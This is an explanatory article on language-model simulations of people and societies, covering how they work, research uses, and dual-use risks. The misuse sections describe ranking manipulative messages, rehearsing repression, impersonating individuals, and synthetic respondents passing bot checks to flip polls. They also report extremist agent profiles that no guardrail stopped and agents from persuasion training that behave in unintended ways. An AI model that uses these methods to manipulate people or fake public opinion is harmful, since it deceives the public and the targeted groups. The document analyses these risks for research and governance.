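# Dual-use risks of language-model simulations of society and politics, and how sensitive research is restricted

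## How language models are used to simulate people and societies

A social simulation is a computer model in which many agents stand for people and interact, so that researchers can study how the group behaves as a whole. Social scientists have built such models for decades, with agents that followed rules written by a programmer. Since 2023, a growing number of models have instead used a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to generate the agents' behaviour. The simulated people can then respond to a news story, argue about it and fill in a questionnaire in ordinary sentences. Research teams have used these simulations to rehearse a stadium evacuation, test changes to a social media feed, and find badly worded survey questions before real people answer them.

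### Agents and personas

Given a passage, a language model computes which words or parts of words are likely to come next, picks one, adds it and repeats. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, describes the model's training as mapping the statistical distribution of human language, mostly as it appears on the web. In much of the training text, people explain what they think. If a passage opens by describing a retired farmer who distrusts the government, the likely continuation will resemble what such a person might write. The model will seldom produce views that are rare in its training text.

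That opening description, called the persona, may be as short as an age, a sex and a level of education, or as long as the transcript of a two-hour interview. An LLM agent is a language model set up to pursue a task or play a role over many steps, with a memory and, usually, a list of possible actions. At each step, ordinary software assembles a prompt from the persona, the current situation and some stored memories. The model returns text, and the software treats it as an action, such as reposting an item or walking to an exit. The software then carries out the action and records it in the agent's memory. Researchers use phrases like the agent "decides" or "remembers" as shorthand for this procedure.

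Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, gave the design the form that most later systems follow. They placed 25 agents in Smallville, a village in the style of the computer game The Sims, and wrote one paragraph about the job and relationships of each. Everything an agent observed went into a "memory stream", a dated list of plain sentences. The list soon grew too long for a prompt, so the software ranked the memories by a score:

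score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term is scaled from 0 to 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. The language model rates each event's importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. Two or three times per simulated day, the model condenses recent memories into general conclusions called "reflections". The software adds these and the agent's plans to the memory stream.

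In the best-known run, the researchers gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days the agents passed on invitations, and five of them turned up. The researchers judged the system by whether its behaviour was believable, which is a less demanding standard than whether real villagers would have done the same. Many later studies have used the same standard. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 generative-agent studies, 15 of which relied on subjective plausibility alone.

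### One simulation, step by step

In *SocioVerse2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write any social simulation as B = f(P, E), where behaviour B depends on the population P and the environment E through a "behaviour engine" f. A second equation, E(t+1) = g(E(t), B(t)), updates the environment at each step based on its current state and the agents' behaviour. In an LLM simulation, f is the language model with its prompts. To run an experiment, a researcher changes E and holds P and f fixed.

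*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) uses a small model of a social media platform to test whether changes to the platform's design could reduce political division on it.

The personas came from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters that records age, income, education, religion, party and ideology. A language model expanded each record into a short biography with a plausible occupation and hobbies.

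In the simulated environment, users could only post, repost and follow one another. Each timeline held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from accounts they did not. Posts that already had many reposts were more likely to appear among the second five, which served as a crude stand-in for a recommendation algorithm.

The simulation then ran for 10,000 steps with 500 users. At each step the software picked a random user, who could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something from the timeline, or follow someone. Each user had about twenty turns.

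Finally, the researchers averaged the results over five runs, because a language model's output varies from run to run. They measured partisan sorting with the E–I index, which is the number of links between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total. It was −0.84, meaning that about 92% of follow links connected users in the same political group. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and 1 when one user has everything. It was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan users also tended to have more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

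Larooij and Törnberg then made six changes to this baseline platform, one at a time. Showing strangers' posts in chronological order, with no boost for popularity, cut the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51 but strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. Favouring posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning moved the E–I index only to −0.74 and concentrated attention on fewer posts. Hiding follower counts or biographies had little effect. The researchers suspect that the problems come from a basic loop in which reposts bring followers and followers bring reposts. Their model supports this only as a possibility, because they built it to reproduce known patterns in a minimal setting and did not fit it to any real platform.

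### The older method: agents that follow written rules

Before language models, a person could read f, the rule that determines how simulated people behave. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households of two groups sit on a grid, and a household moves when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even a mild preference for such neighbours separates the groups sharply. The whole rule fits in one sentence, and anyone can change the threshold and see the result.

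Other agent-based models use simplified equations of behaviour or utility functions, which score how much an agent prefers each outcome. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points to their main practical weakness, which is that rule-based agents adapt poorly and researchers must redesign them by hand for each new population or scenario. They also have no natural way to handle language. A rule can make a simulated crowd walk faster when an alarm sounds, but the wording of an announcement has no effect unless a programmer has anticipated it. With a language model as f, researchers can put the announcement in the prompt.

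When a language model replaces explicit rules in a simulation, nobody can read the rules that the simulated people follow. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, connect this to an old difficulty called equifinality, in which quite different individual rules produce the same overall pattern. With explicit rules, researchers can eliminate some candidates by testing parameters and discarding versions that fail to reproduce other known patterns. When the mechanism is in a language model's weights, a wrong account of how people behave can produce a plausible overall result, and there is no equation to check. For research that aims to explain causes, Taillandier and colleagues therefore favour hybrids that use the language model as a limited component of an explicit, inspectable simulation. Some systems already do this by having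 the model propose an action and ordinary code determine whether the action is possible and what follows from it.

### Respondents, individuals and societies

"LLM social simulation" covers three kinds of system, which differ in what they need as input and in what they produce.

The simplest kind of simulation is the synthetic respondent, an agent that answers survey or focus-group questions in place of a person. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes an influential early version by Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-3 detailed demographic backstories and compared the answers of these "silicon samples" with real survey results. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), a language model infers written profiles from people's behavioural data. One agent per profile then estimates how answers to a question would divide,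 and the researchers combine the estimates for a group such as people aged 30 to 49. The respondents do not interact, and only the group result matters. An agent that answers political questions is a synthetic voter. Political campaigns have also taken an interest in the technique.

A simulated individual is a copy of one particular person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's transcript into the prompt, told the model to imitate the speaker and asked new questions. When given survey answers as well as the interview, the simulation matched 73% of the person's real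 answers on a standard social survey, compared with 60% when given only demographics. This method needs far more data about each person than simulating a group does, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a group average.

Researchers build societies of agents to study how the agents interact. Smallville was one, and so is the platform that Larooij and Törnberg built. Zhang and colleagues list later simulations with 10,000 agents in a city and up to a million on a social network. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadian adults would judge their country's AI strategy, researchers have used such agents to study a universal basic income and ways of reducing vaccine hesitancy. An agent can also represent an organisation. Le and colleagues had agents play the parties affected by AI policies, from chipmakers to research laboratories, and predict who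 would gain or lose. One prompt covering all the parties gave better predictions than a separate agent for each, and letting the agents talk to each other did not consistently improve the results.

### What researchers use them for

Emergency planning offers the clearest case of a simulation that changed what an institution does. Rule-based models handle crowd flow and bottlenecks well, but they have more trouble with people who misread a vague announcement or turn back to look for a relative. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. In the first prototype, 100 agents spread misinterpretations of a lockdown notice online. The planners doubted its value because much of the real communication would take place in private channels, and nobody could check the simulation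 against it. The project then moved to the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year and can be observed directly.

In the earlier simulation, the students all acted alone. Observing the real ceremony in May 2025 showed that this was a serious gap, because more than half of those present were family and friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The final version had nearly 13,000 agents, including relatives and volunteer coordinators. Each received official announcements, messages from its own group chat and a description of its surroundings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose where each agent would go and wrote its messages, while a rule-based controller moved the agent through the stadium and prevented collisions.

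In a simulated severe-weather alert, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time needed for 80% of the crowd to leave by 23%. Repositioning the coordinators, the planners' first idea, made little difference. The university began a feasibility review of the exit and adopted two other proposals from the project, one on how coordinators should direct people during a localised threat and one on separate procedures for different emergencies. The 23% reduction is a comparison between two simulated runs, and the planners had checked the model only against a calm, ordinary departure, so its predictions for a panic are extrapolations.

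Simulation is attractive for testing social media rules because outsiders can rarely experiment on a live platform. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of getting users to engage with verified news. They showed feeds of 40 real Twitter/X posts to 13,835 agents over 20 rounds. With an unmodified feed, each agent engaged with news 0.027 times per round on average. Adding two news posts raised this to 0.227, attributing the same two posts to celebrities raised it to 0.347, and moving them to the top of the feed raised it to 1.618.

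The first of these effects has some support from a study of people. Per unit of extra news in the feed, adding posts worked about as well as in an earlier field experiment with YouTube users (1.33 for two added posts and 1.11 for four, against 1.36 in the field experiment). No comparable human study supports the largest effect, and part of it may be an artefact of how language models read a feed. Even in the unmodified feed, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas a language model takes in all 40 posts as one long text and is known to be sensitive to position in long inputs. The researchers therefore propose using the method to choose which ideas to test on people.

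Piloting a social science experiment requires even less of the simulation. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs a draft study on 50 synthetic participants and examines the reasoning the model generates before each answer. One draft question asked how often respondents had encountered online content created or modified with AI. Personas with little knowledge of AI reasoned that they would probably miss such content and chose "rarely", while knowledgeable ones reasoned that they would spot it and chose "often". The question was therefore measuring respondents' confidence that they could detect AI content as well as their exposure to it, and the tool proposed asking about content they *believed* to be AI-made. Twelve experienced researchers tried the tool on their own studies and found it useful. A question that can be read in conflicting ways is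 faulty no matter who reads it, so piloting can work even when the synthetic participants represent the public poorly.

### The case that the method is promising

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, hold that the technique can go much further than this. Their definition is demanding: the simulation should yield accurate and verifiable data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. Such data would help because studies of real people are expensive, struggle to recruit representative samples and miss those who decline to take part. Early results are encouraging, they argue, even though most studies have used only a small fraction of the available techniques. In the largest test they review, GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in effects across 70 survey experiments after a simple prompt. What remains, in their view,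 is a set of five tractable problems:

- Diversity. Models give answers that are too uniform. In a game where players pick a number from 11 to 20, models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people spread out widely around a median of 17. Richer personas, such as interview transcripts, should help.
- Bias. Models misrepresent particular groups, for instance by portraying everyone in a minority as the same stereotype.
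- Sycophancy. Developers train models to please their users, and an agreeable assistant makes a poor imitation of a disagreeable person. Asking the model to forecast as an expert, without playing the person, may reduce the effect.
- Alienness. A model can match human answers by a process quite unlike human thought, and then go wrong in the details.
- Generalization. Success on well-known surveys of well-studied populations may not carry over to new questions, which are the ones science most needs answered.

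Anthis and colleagues expect better prompting and training to help with the first three. They consider the last two more fundamental and rely largely on better theory and general progress in AI to address them. They recommend using simulations now for pilots and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm, and later for replicating experiments and for complete studies, including some that are impossible with human subjects, such as a trial of a large-scale government policy.

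Agnew and colleagues, whom Anthis and colleagues cite, concluded that proposals to replace participants with language models conflict with the values that underlie research with human beings. Other critics think language models are so unlike people that no refinement will close the gap. Anthis and colleagues answer the second objection by saying that theory can settle only so much and that the question needs rigorous testing.

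Taillandier and colleagues consider exploratory use of these simulations defensible if the patterns persist after a change of random seed, a rewording of the prompt and a switch to another model. They argue that an unconstrained language model cannot support precise forecasts of an election or of a policy's effects, but leave open whether that limit is permanent. A simulated trial of an entire policy is also the hardest use to verify, because no human study of the same scale exists for comparison. As a partial remedy, Anthis and colleagues propose testing individual components of the simulated system on real people.

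## What dual use means for a simulation of people

Emergency planners working with Li and colleagues used a simulation to find which changes would get a crowd out of a stadium faster. The same kind of simulation can show which conditions would keep the crowd inside longest. Such a tool is called dual-use, a term from arms control that has two meanings.

### Two senses of the term

*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) compares how governments and scientists have used the term "dual use" for nuclear, biological and information technology. The European Commission applies it to goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and US export rules take a similar approach. In this sense, an item is dual-use because of what it can do, whoever owns it. For example, equipment that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb.

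The other sense contrasts beneficial uses with harmful ones. Herbert Lin's chapter in the same volume gives a common definition, "technology intended for beneficial purposes that can also be misused for harmful purposes". In this sense, the user and the context matter as well as the item. *Limits of Dual Use*, a letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*, dates this sense to the period after 2001, when Australian researchers inadvertently created a mouse poxvirus with 100% lethality. The two senses lead to different controls. Reports by the US National Academies in 2004 and 2017 rejected export controls for dual-use research in the life sciences, which now have their own rules for weighing risky experiments.

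Knowledge or a tool is dual use if it can bring substantial benefit and can also be used to do serious harm. For simulations of people, this definition fits better than one based on civil and military use, because a civilian use can be harmful and a military use beneficial. For example, an interior ministry might simulate protesters to learn how to keep them at home, while an army might simulate a flooded town to plan its evacuation.

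These definitions still differ in scope. Harris describes a proposal from the University of Maryland that also covers research whose harm is accidental. In *Thorny Roses*, a study of dual use in language technology, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) count only the intentional, malicious reuse of something developed without harmful intent. Leaving out accidents makes sense for simulations, because measures against misuse do little to prevent mistakes. Requiring that the developer meant no harm is less helpful, because it would exclude a simulator that a police state commissioned to plan repression, even though a relief agency could put the same software to good use.

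### One estimate, opposite goals

In the notation introduced earlier, behaviour depends on a population P and an environment E. An intervention x is a change to that environment, such as a message, a new rule or an extra exit. A simulator estimates

p(b | P, x)

which is the probability that population P responds with behaviour b if someone carries out x. The user supplies two further things: a set X of interventions they are able to carry out, and a score U(b) for how much they want each response. They then choose

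x* = the x in X that maximises Σ p(b | P, x) · U(b)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The simulator needs no information about U to produce p, so the same estimate works with any score.

Suppose 57% of a population intends to get vaccinated, and a simulator predicts that this would change to 62% after message A, 58% after message B and 51% after message C. A health department would use these predictions to choose A, while a campaigner against vaccination would use them to choose C. A more accurate simulator would let both choose with more confidence, so better prediction alone cannot favour the department.

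*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of this kind across experimental conditions to get GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments. The researchers also examined misuse by testing whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology. A model that refuses to write such content might still help someone pick the most damaging item from an existing set. Bickley concludes that safeguards may need to cover ranking and targeting as well as writing.

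A user who only wants to pick the best option can also tolerate some kinds of error. Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones but was often good at ranking them. If the real effects in the vaccination example were half the predicted size, message A would raise intentions by 2.5 percentage points and message C would lower them by 3. The department and the campaigner would still make the same choices.

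The concern predates ChatGPT. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cites a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which a dialogue agent simulated ways a conversation could continue and used them to choose messages that would get a target response from a person. The 2021 report warns that such techniques could make scams more effective, extract private information or help manipulate the other person.

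Users do not necessarily gain equally from a simulator. One user may have more interventions to choose from than another, and the simulator may be accurate for some populations and poor for others. A developer can also restrict which questions the simulator answers. These differences can favour good uses, but improving overall accuracy does not create them.

Some benefits of simulation do not depend on choosing the best action. Li and colleagues argue that policy work seldom consists of picking that action from a forecast. Their planners used recorded runs to train volunteers, and when early versions contained mistakes, the planners explained details of the event that the researchers had missed. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) goes further and argues that prediction should not be the primary goal of social simulation. Researchers who follow that advice may produce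 less that a manipulator can use directly. But the protection is only partial, because an explanation of how a group behaves usually implies some predictions about it.

### Evacuation and immigration

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) illustrates dual use with two simulations, each with a promising use and a dangerous one.

The first simulation models people at a large event. Organisers can use it to find weak points in an evacuation plan before an emergency, and Luo and colleagues cite the stadium project as their example of this use. An attacker could use it to maximise disruption and harm by ranking the same options from slowest evacuation to fastest.

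The planners also simulated a bomb threat. Opening the unused northwest exit helped in that scenario too, except when the threat was near the exit itself. This result gives the planners a reason to prepare an alternative route, but it would also show an attacker how the location of a threat changes its effect. An outsider can't open exits, instruct volunteers or send official announcements as the planners can, and would also need to obtain the simulation or build another one while knowing less about the venue.

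The second simulation models how immigrant populations in a country behave. A government could use it to test how different support policies affect employment, education, housing stability or access to healthcare. In the dangerous version, "nativist leaders" use it to predict how immigrants will respond to different enforcement operations and find the strategy that deports or excludes the most people. Much of the same knowledge would serve both purposes. A model that predicts when families stop visiting clinics for fear of arrest could help a health department persuade them to return, but it could also help an enforcement agency anticipate where they will go.

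Luo and colleagues also warn that leaders could cite the immigration forecasts to justify harsher border controls or unequal treatment of national, ethnic or religious groups. The formula above does not cover this use, because a forecast that looks authoritative can serve as a justification even if it is wrong.

### Whether the difference lies in power

Luo and colleagues write that the technology is the same in both cases and that "the difference lies in the power dynamics" between the institutions that use the simulation and the people it represents. But a single government may run both the support programmes and the deportations, with the same authority over the same immigrants. The two uses then differ in the government's goal rather than its power. The evacuation case fits the claim even less well, because the attacker has less institutional power over the crowd than the organisers do.

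In his chapter, Lin emphasizes purpose. He argues that a gun has the same physical effect whoever fires it, but society benefits when the police use it properly and suffers when criminals use it. He adds that not every police use is beneficial. The comparison suggests that harm depends on users' aims and abilities.

Power determines which interventions are in the set X. A migrants' support group with the deportation simulation could warn families, but it could not deport anyone. Power also influences the score U, because people who can vote, go to court or inspect the model have some means of pushing an institution's goals towards their own interests. Many immigrants have few such means. The claim is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why a harmful goal may go unchecked than of what separates the two uses. It also helps explain why the three preconditions that Luo and colleagues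 propose for policy simulations include participation by the people simulated and accountability to them.

Powerful institutions often decide what counts as harm. Kaffee and colleagues distinguish "violence" from "sanction", which is violence that those in power see as justified, such as a legal penalty. Their definition of dual use focuses on violence, so it might exclude a lawful deportation campaign, which is one of the two main examples that Luo and colleagues give. Some voters would call more effective enforcement of immigration law a benefit. No definition can settle that political disagreement, but one that excludes whatever the authorities approve would miss cases where the simulated people have the least protection.

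### Harms that need a different remedy

A single study can carry several risks. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) examines how extremist agents influence simulated societies. Its agent profiles produced election-fraud narratives and calls for bank runs, and no safety guardrail stopped them, so another user could misuse the profiles. The paper also warns that readers may mistake the results for direct evidence about real social groups. Withholding the profiles would reduce the risk of misuse but would not prevent this misreading.

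**A wrong simulation misleads an honest user.** In the vaccination example, the health department expects message A to raise intentions by five points and gets 2.5, perhaps after paying for a campaign that was worth running only at the higher figure. The remedy is to validate the simulation by comparing it with real people, then correct it or limit its use. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) finds little consensus on what it takes to show that simulated participants are valid stand-ins for people. Policy forecasts are even harder to validate because, as Luo and colleagues point out, nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy that was not chosen. Validation does not prevent misuse, and it may make misuse more effective, because the campaigner against vaccination can use the corrected simulator too.

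**A study can harm its participants.** Li and colleagues interviewed university staff and recorded the crowd at a graduation ceremony, with the approval of an ethics review board. A leak of the interviews or identifiable footage could harm the people in them, but consent and secure storage reduce that risk. If someone misused the finished simulation, the misuse would harm people at a later ceremony. Consent forms cannot protect these people, most of whom had no part in the study. Kaffee and colleagues observe that ethics review focuses on individual research subjects and gives less attention to the wider social effects of research.

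**Agents act on real people.** *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) tests how well language models can predict the comments of particular users. Models with additional training performed strongly with only five to ten examples of a user's past activity. A predicted comment affects nobody while it stays on a researcher's computer, but it becomes an impersonation if someone posts it from a fake account. The paper warns that many such accounts could work together. Posting also creates activity that can be looked for on the platform, and *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) considers detecting AI-run accounts in human networks essential to limiting their harm. The same study found that agents were less willing to post harmful content when made aware of the potential harm, but a malicious operator could omit that step.

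A campaign could use a simulation in private to choose its most manipulative message and then have a real person post it. Detecting fake accounts would not help, because both the post and the account would look ordinary. Measures against this misuse have to take effect earlier, when someone decides who may use the simulator and for what purpose.

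## How a simulation could be turned against the people it models

Someone could turn a simulation against the people it models in six ways, one of which is using it to choose a manipulative message in private. Each also requires something a simulation cannot supply, such as an audience, a police force or accounts with a polling company. Researchers have demonstrated several of the technical steps, though often only on simulated people. In most cases, the harm to real people is inferred.

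| Pathway | What the simulation adds | What else the user needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing messages | A quick, private ranking of many drafts | A way to reach the audience and check real reactions | Experiments support the ranking; manipulation is an inference |
| Finding influential people | An estimate of how messages spread from different starting points | A map of the real network and access to its members | Experiments on simulated people only |
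| Rehearsing repression | A forecast of reactions to each measure | Power to carry out the measures, and records to check forecasts against | Inference; suitable software exists |
| Imitating individuals | Text in a particular person's manner | Past posts, and an account or outlet that readers trust | Experiments show partial imitation; harm is an inference |
| Faking public opinion | Plausible answers in any quantity | An outlet for a fake poll, or places in a real survey's sample | Experiments show agents completing surveys; the effect on polls is a calculation |
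| Running an AI swarm | Agents with personas and memories | Accounts, infrastructure and an audience | Experiments cover components; the combined effect is an inference |

### Testing messages before release

A campaign with a simulated audience can show every draft of a message to agents given the target group's personas, keep the drafts that score best, rewrite them and repeat. If it tested its messages on real people, it would have to pay them, wait for their answers and risk one of them talking to a journalist.

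Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, built most of this loop to test how easily a simulated opinion changes. They took 1,821 Reddit conversations about three families of AI models and hid one user's last message in each. A language model then estimated from the rest of the conversation whether that user opposed the AI model under discussion (−1), was neutral (0) or supported it (+1). The estimate matched the stance in the hidden message 77.6% of the time, although a language model had also judged that stance. Another model then rewrote the last message from someone else in the conversation, and the first model estimated the user's stance again.

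Paraphrasing the message hardly changed the average stance (−0.007). Adding arguments raised it by 0.080, and replacing the message with a meme raised it by 0.088, although memes also turned more of the simulated users against the AI model. The strategies ranked in the same order in another 1,200 conversations about nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and a share offering by SpaceX. The researchers did not test whether real users would change their minds. They warn that someone could still reuse the rewriting strategies for persuasion or to fabricate public opinion.

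Real people can be much harder to persuade than simulated ones. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) measured how persuasion changed participants' environmental intentions. Real participants' score rose by about 0.008, from 0.729 to 0.737, while the scores of two kinds of artificial participant rose by 0.097 and 0.144, or 12 and 18 times as much. If a simulation exaggerated every message's effect equally, it would still rank the messages correctly, as in the vaccination example. But personalising the messages clearly changed what artificial participants reported doing and made little difference to what real participants reported. A campaign could therefore rank its messages by differences that do not exist among real people.

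Other comparisons favour the method. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), simulated messages encouraging people to vote produced the same pattern of effects as a real experiment by Bond and colleagues, though the effects were again exaggerated. The language model's training data may have included the original experiment, which would make this an easier test. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* addresses that problem by including studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, and the predictions remained accurate for them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring their use, also did well.

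The same research examined 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions against one another. A campaign faces a similar task when it chooses from a long list of options. The predictions were less accurate for these studies, but still about as good as the pooled forecasts of experts. A campaign could get advice of roughly that quality without telling any experts what it was planning.

A user can also train a model on the simulated reactions, rewarding whatever persuades the agents. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies how such training can make a model behave in ways its developers did not intend. The paper cautions that its simulated agents may not respond as people do, so a model trained this way could become good at persuading other language models but gain much less influence over humans.

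### Finding the people who matter most in a network

A manipulator with few accounts or little money would want to know where in a network to use them. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* comes closest to testing this. The researchers built societies of 104 agents and, in most runs, gave five of them a profile that fixed their views at one end of a seven-point scale. The agents exchanged messages for up to five rounds and then rated their own views and intentions, such as whether they would share misinformation. The main measure was

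drift = average rating at the end − average rating before the agents interacted

with the sign set so that a positive number means movement towards the extremists.

In a simulated congressional election, the drift averaged between 2.8 and 2.9 points when GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus generated the agents' behaviour, but 0.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a simulated financial crisis, the drift was 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten.

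In an epidemic scenario, the researchers placed the extremists at random, in the best-connected positions or in a cluster, and tested each arrangement with two models of how information spreads. Five of the six combinations gave a drift between 3.1 and 3.4. Placing the extremists in the best-connected positions gave a drift of 3.7 with one model, but no more drift than random placement with the other.

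These figures probably overstate the extremists' influence. The baseline is a survey taken before any interaction, so the measured drift includes any shift that five rounds of talk about a crisis would have caused without extremists. One extremist and ten produced nearly the same result, as would be expected if the talk itself caused most of the shift.

Only the fourth scenario had a proper control group. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. With extremists who always betrayed, the cooperation rate fell from 95% to 83% for GPT-5.5 and from 78% to 65% for another model, GLM-4.7. The rate covers all the agents, so with five extremists, their own betrayals would account for up to five points of each drop. The rest of the drop suggests that the extremists changed how the others played.

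The paper warns that similar methods could help someone identify "high-impact injection points". Its results would be of little use to a manipulator, because placement seldom mattered and the drift varied threefold with the choice of language model. A manipulator could also find the best-connected people in a real network without a language model, using only a record of who is linked to whom.

An LLM simulation could estimate how a story changes as it passes from person to person. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) found that agents with partisan personas heavily distorted political news. A manipulator might use such a result to choose which communities to target first with a rumour, but would still need a way to reach them.

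### Rehearsing repression

Luo and colleagues' example of leaders who simulate immigrants' responses to enforcement operations is hypothetical, but software for this kind of question exists. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) presents a general-purpose simulator with a ready-made scenario called "Rebellion". Simulated citizens weigh their grievances and may rebel, while a simulated government chooses how to repress them. The stated goal is to study how different repression strategies affect social stability. The description calls the regimes "unjust", which suggests no sympathy for them, but a real government could run the scenario to find the strategy that deters the most people from rebelling.

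The scenario's existence shows that such a rehearsal is easy to set up, but not that its forecasts are accurate. They could well be poor, because people who fear their government hide their opinions in surveys and online. Personas built from those sources would make the population look more obedient than it is, and the model's training text would be missing the same opinions.

A government may hold records of past protests, arrests and raids that outside researchers lack, and could check the simulated reactions against them. It also has the police and legal authority to act on the forecast. Even an inaccurate forecast could do harm, because a government that wrongly expects little resistance may order a crackdown it would otherwise have avoided.

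### Imitating real individuals

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* measures how well a model can imitate a particular person. In a task called conditioned comment prediction, the researchers give a model up to 29 of a user's earlier replies, each with the post it answered. The model then predicts the user's reply to a new post, and the researchers compare the prediction with the real reply. They tested three small open-weight models on 650 users per language, covering English and German speakers on X and Luxembourgish speakers in a news site's comment section. They also trained each model further on the replies of 3,800 other users per language.

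One of the measures is the distance in meaning between the generated reply and the real one, on a scale where 0 is identical and 2 is the maximum. For the model Llama 3.1 in English, the average distances were:

| | No information about the user | With the user's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 0.615 | 0.428 |
| After extra training | 0.418 | 0.399 |

Training on strangers' replies helped slightly more than showing the model the user's own history. Once the model had that training, adding the user's history reduced the distance by only 0.019. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people on X generally reply rather than how the individual does.

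The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. One user wrote of Skittles, "Never really liked Skittles. Now I know why", and the trained model predicted "Now I know why I never liked them". Another user answered a complaint about a pointless meeting with "Story of my life", but the model predicted "You should be grateful you have a job".

The paper's ethics section warns that five to ten past posts are enough for strong performance, so an impersonator could use public posts without breaking into an account. The results support a more limited warning. Without extra training, the model needed about five examples before its replies had a normal length and format. Accuracy was still improving at 29 examples, and scores were low throughout. A few posts can be enough to produce a passable comment in roughly the user's manner, but not to reliably predict what that user would say.

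The method also worked less well outside English. Extra training did not bring the German replies closer in meaning to the real ones, and it made the Luxembourgish replies worse. However, the models were trained on a single graphics processor and had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so larger models may do better.

An impersonator only needs to write something that readers will accept, even if it differs from what the person would actually say. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* tested this on a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom, using answers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which an audience questions politicians and other public figures. Some participants saw one answer with the speaker's name, and others saw the real answer beside a generated one. At first, participants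 did not know that a language model had written some of the answers. They rated the generated answers as more authentic, relevant and coherent than the real ones.

The researchers in that survey vouched for every answer by presenting it as a quotation from the programme. A real impostor would need an account or publication that readers already trust. Politicians can also publicly deny a false quotation, but a private citizen might never learn of a fake comment in their name.

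### Passing off simulated opinion as real

The simplest way to fake public opinion is to run a poll on synthetic respondents and publish it as a poll of people. This requires only a news outlet or political audience that does not ask how the pollster found the participants. A more ambitious user could add synthetic respondents to a reputable pollster's survey, so that the pollster publishes the false result.

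Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to test whether a language model could pass as a human survey respondent. The agent gave each synthetic respondent a persona and a memory of its earlier answers, and OpenAI's o4-mini chose the responses. Westwood ran it 300 times on each of 20 standard questions that survey companies and researchers use to catch bots and careless participants. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

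A single added instruction was enough to bias the answers. Without one, 86.3% of the synthetic respondents named China as the main military rival of the United States. When they were told never to answer negatively about China, 11.7% named it. Instructions to favour one party moved the Republican share in a question about the 2028 presidential election from 38.3% to either 97.3% or 1.0%, depending on the party. The respondents still reported the same party affiliations as before, so the make-up of the sample would not reveal the bias.

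Westwood then calculated how many such respondents would change a close poll. If a candidate leads by a fraction L among n people, the lead amounts to

L × n people

and a slightly larger number of fake supporters for the other candidate reverses it. A one-point lead among 1,600 people, for example, is 16 people, so 17 fake responses would be enough. Across seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, the number needed to change the leader ranged from 10 to 52. Moving the new result beyond the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per response.

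Westwood did not insert responses into any of these polls. According to the article, an attacker would have to obtain accounts with the survey company and then be selected for the sample. Polls that recruit people by random telephone dialling or from lists of addresses are probably immune.

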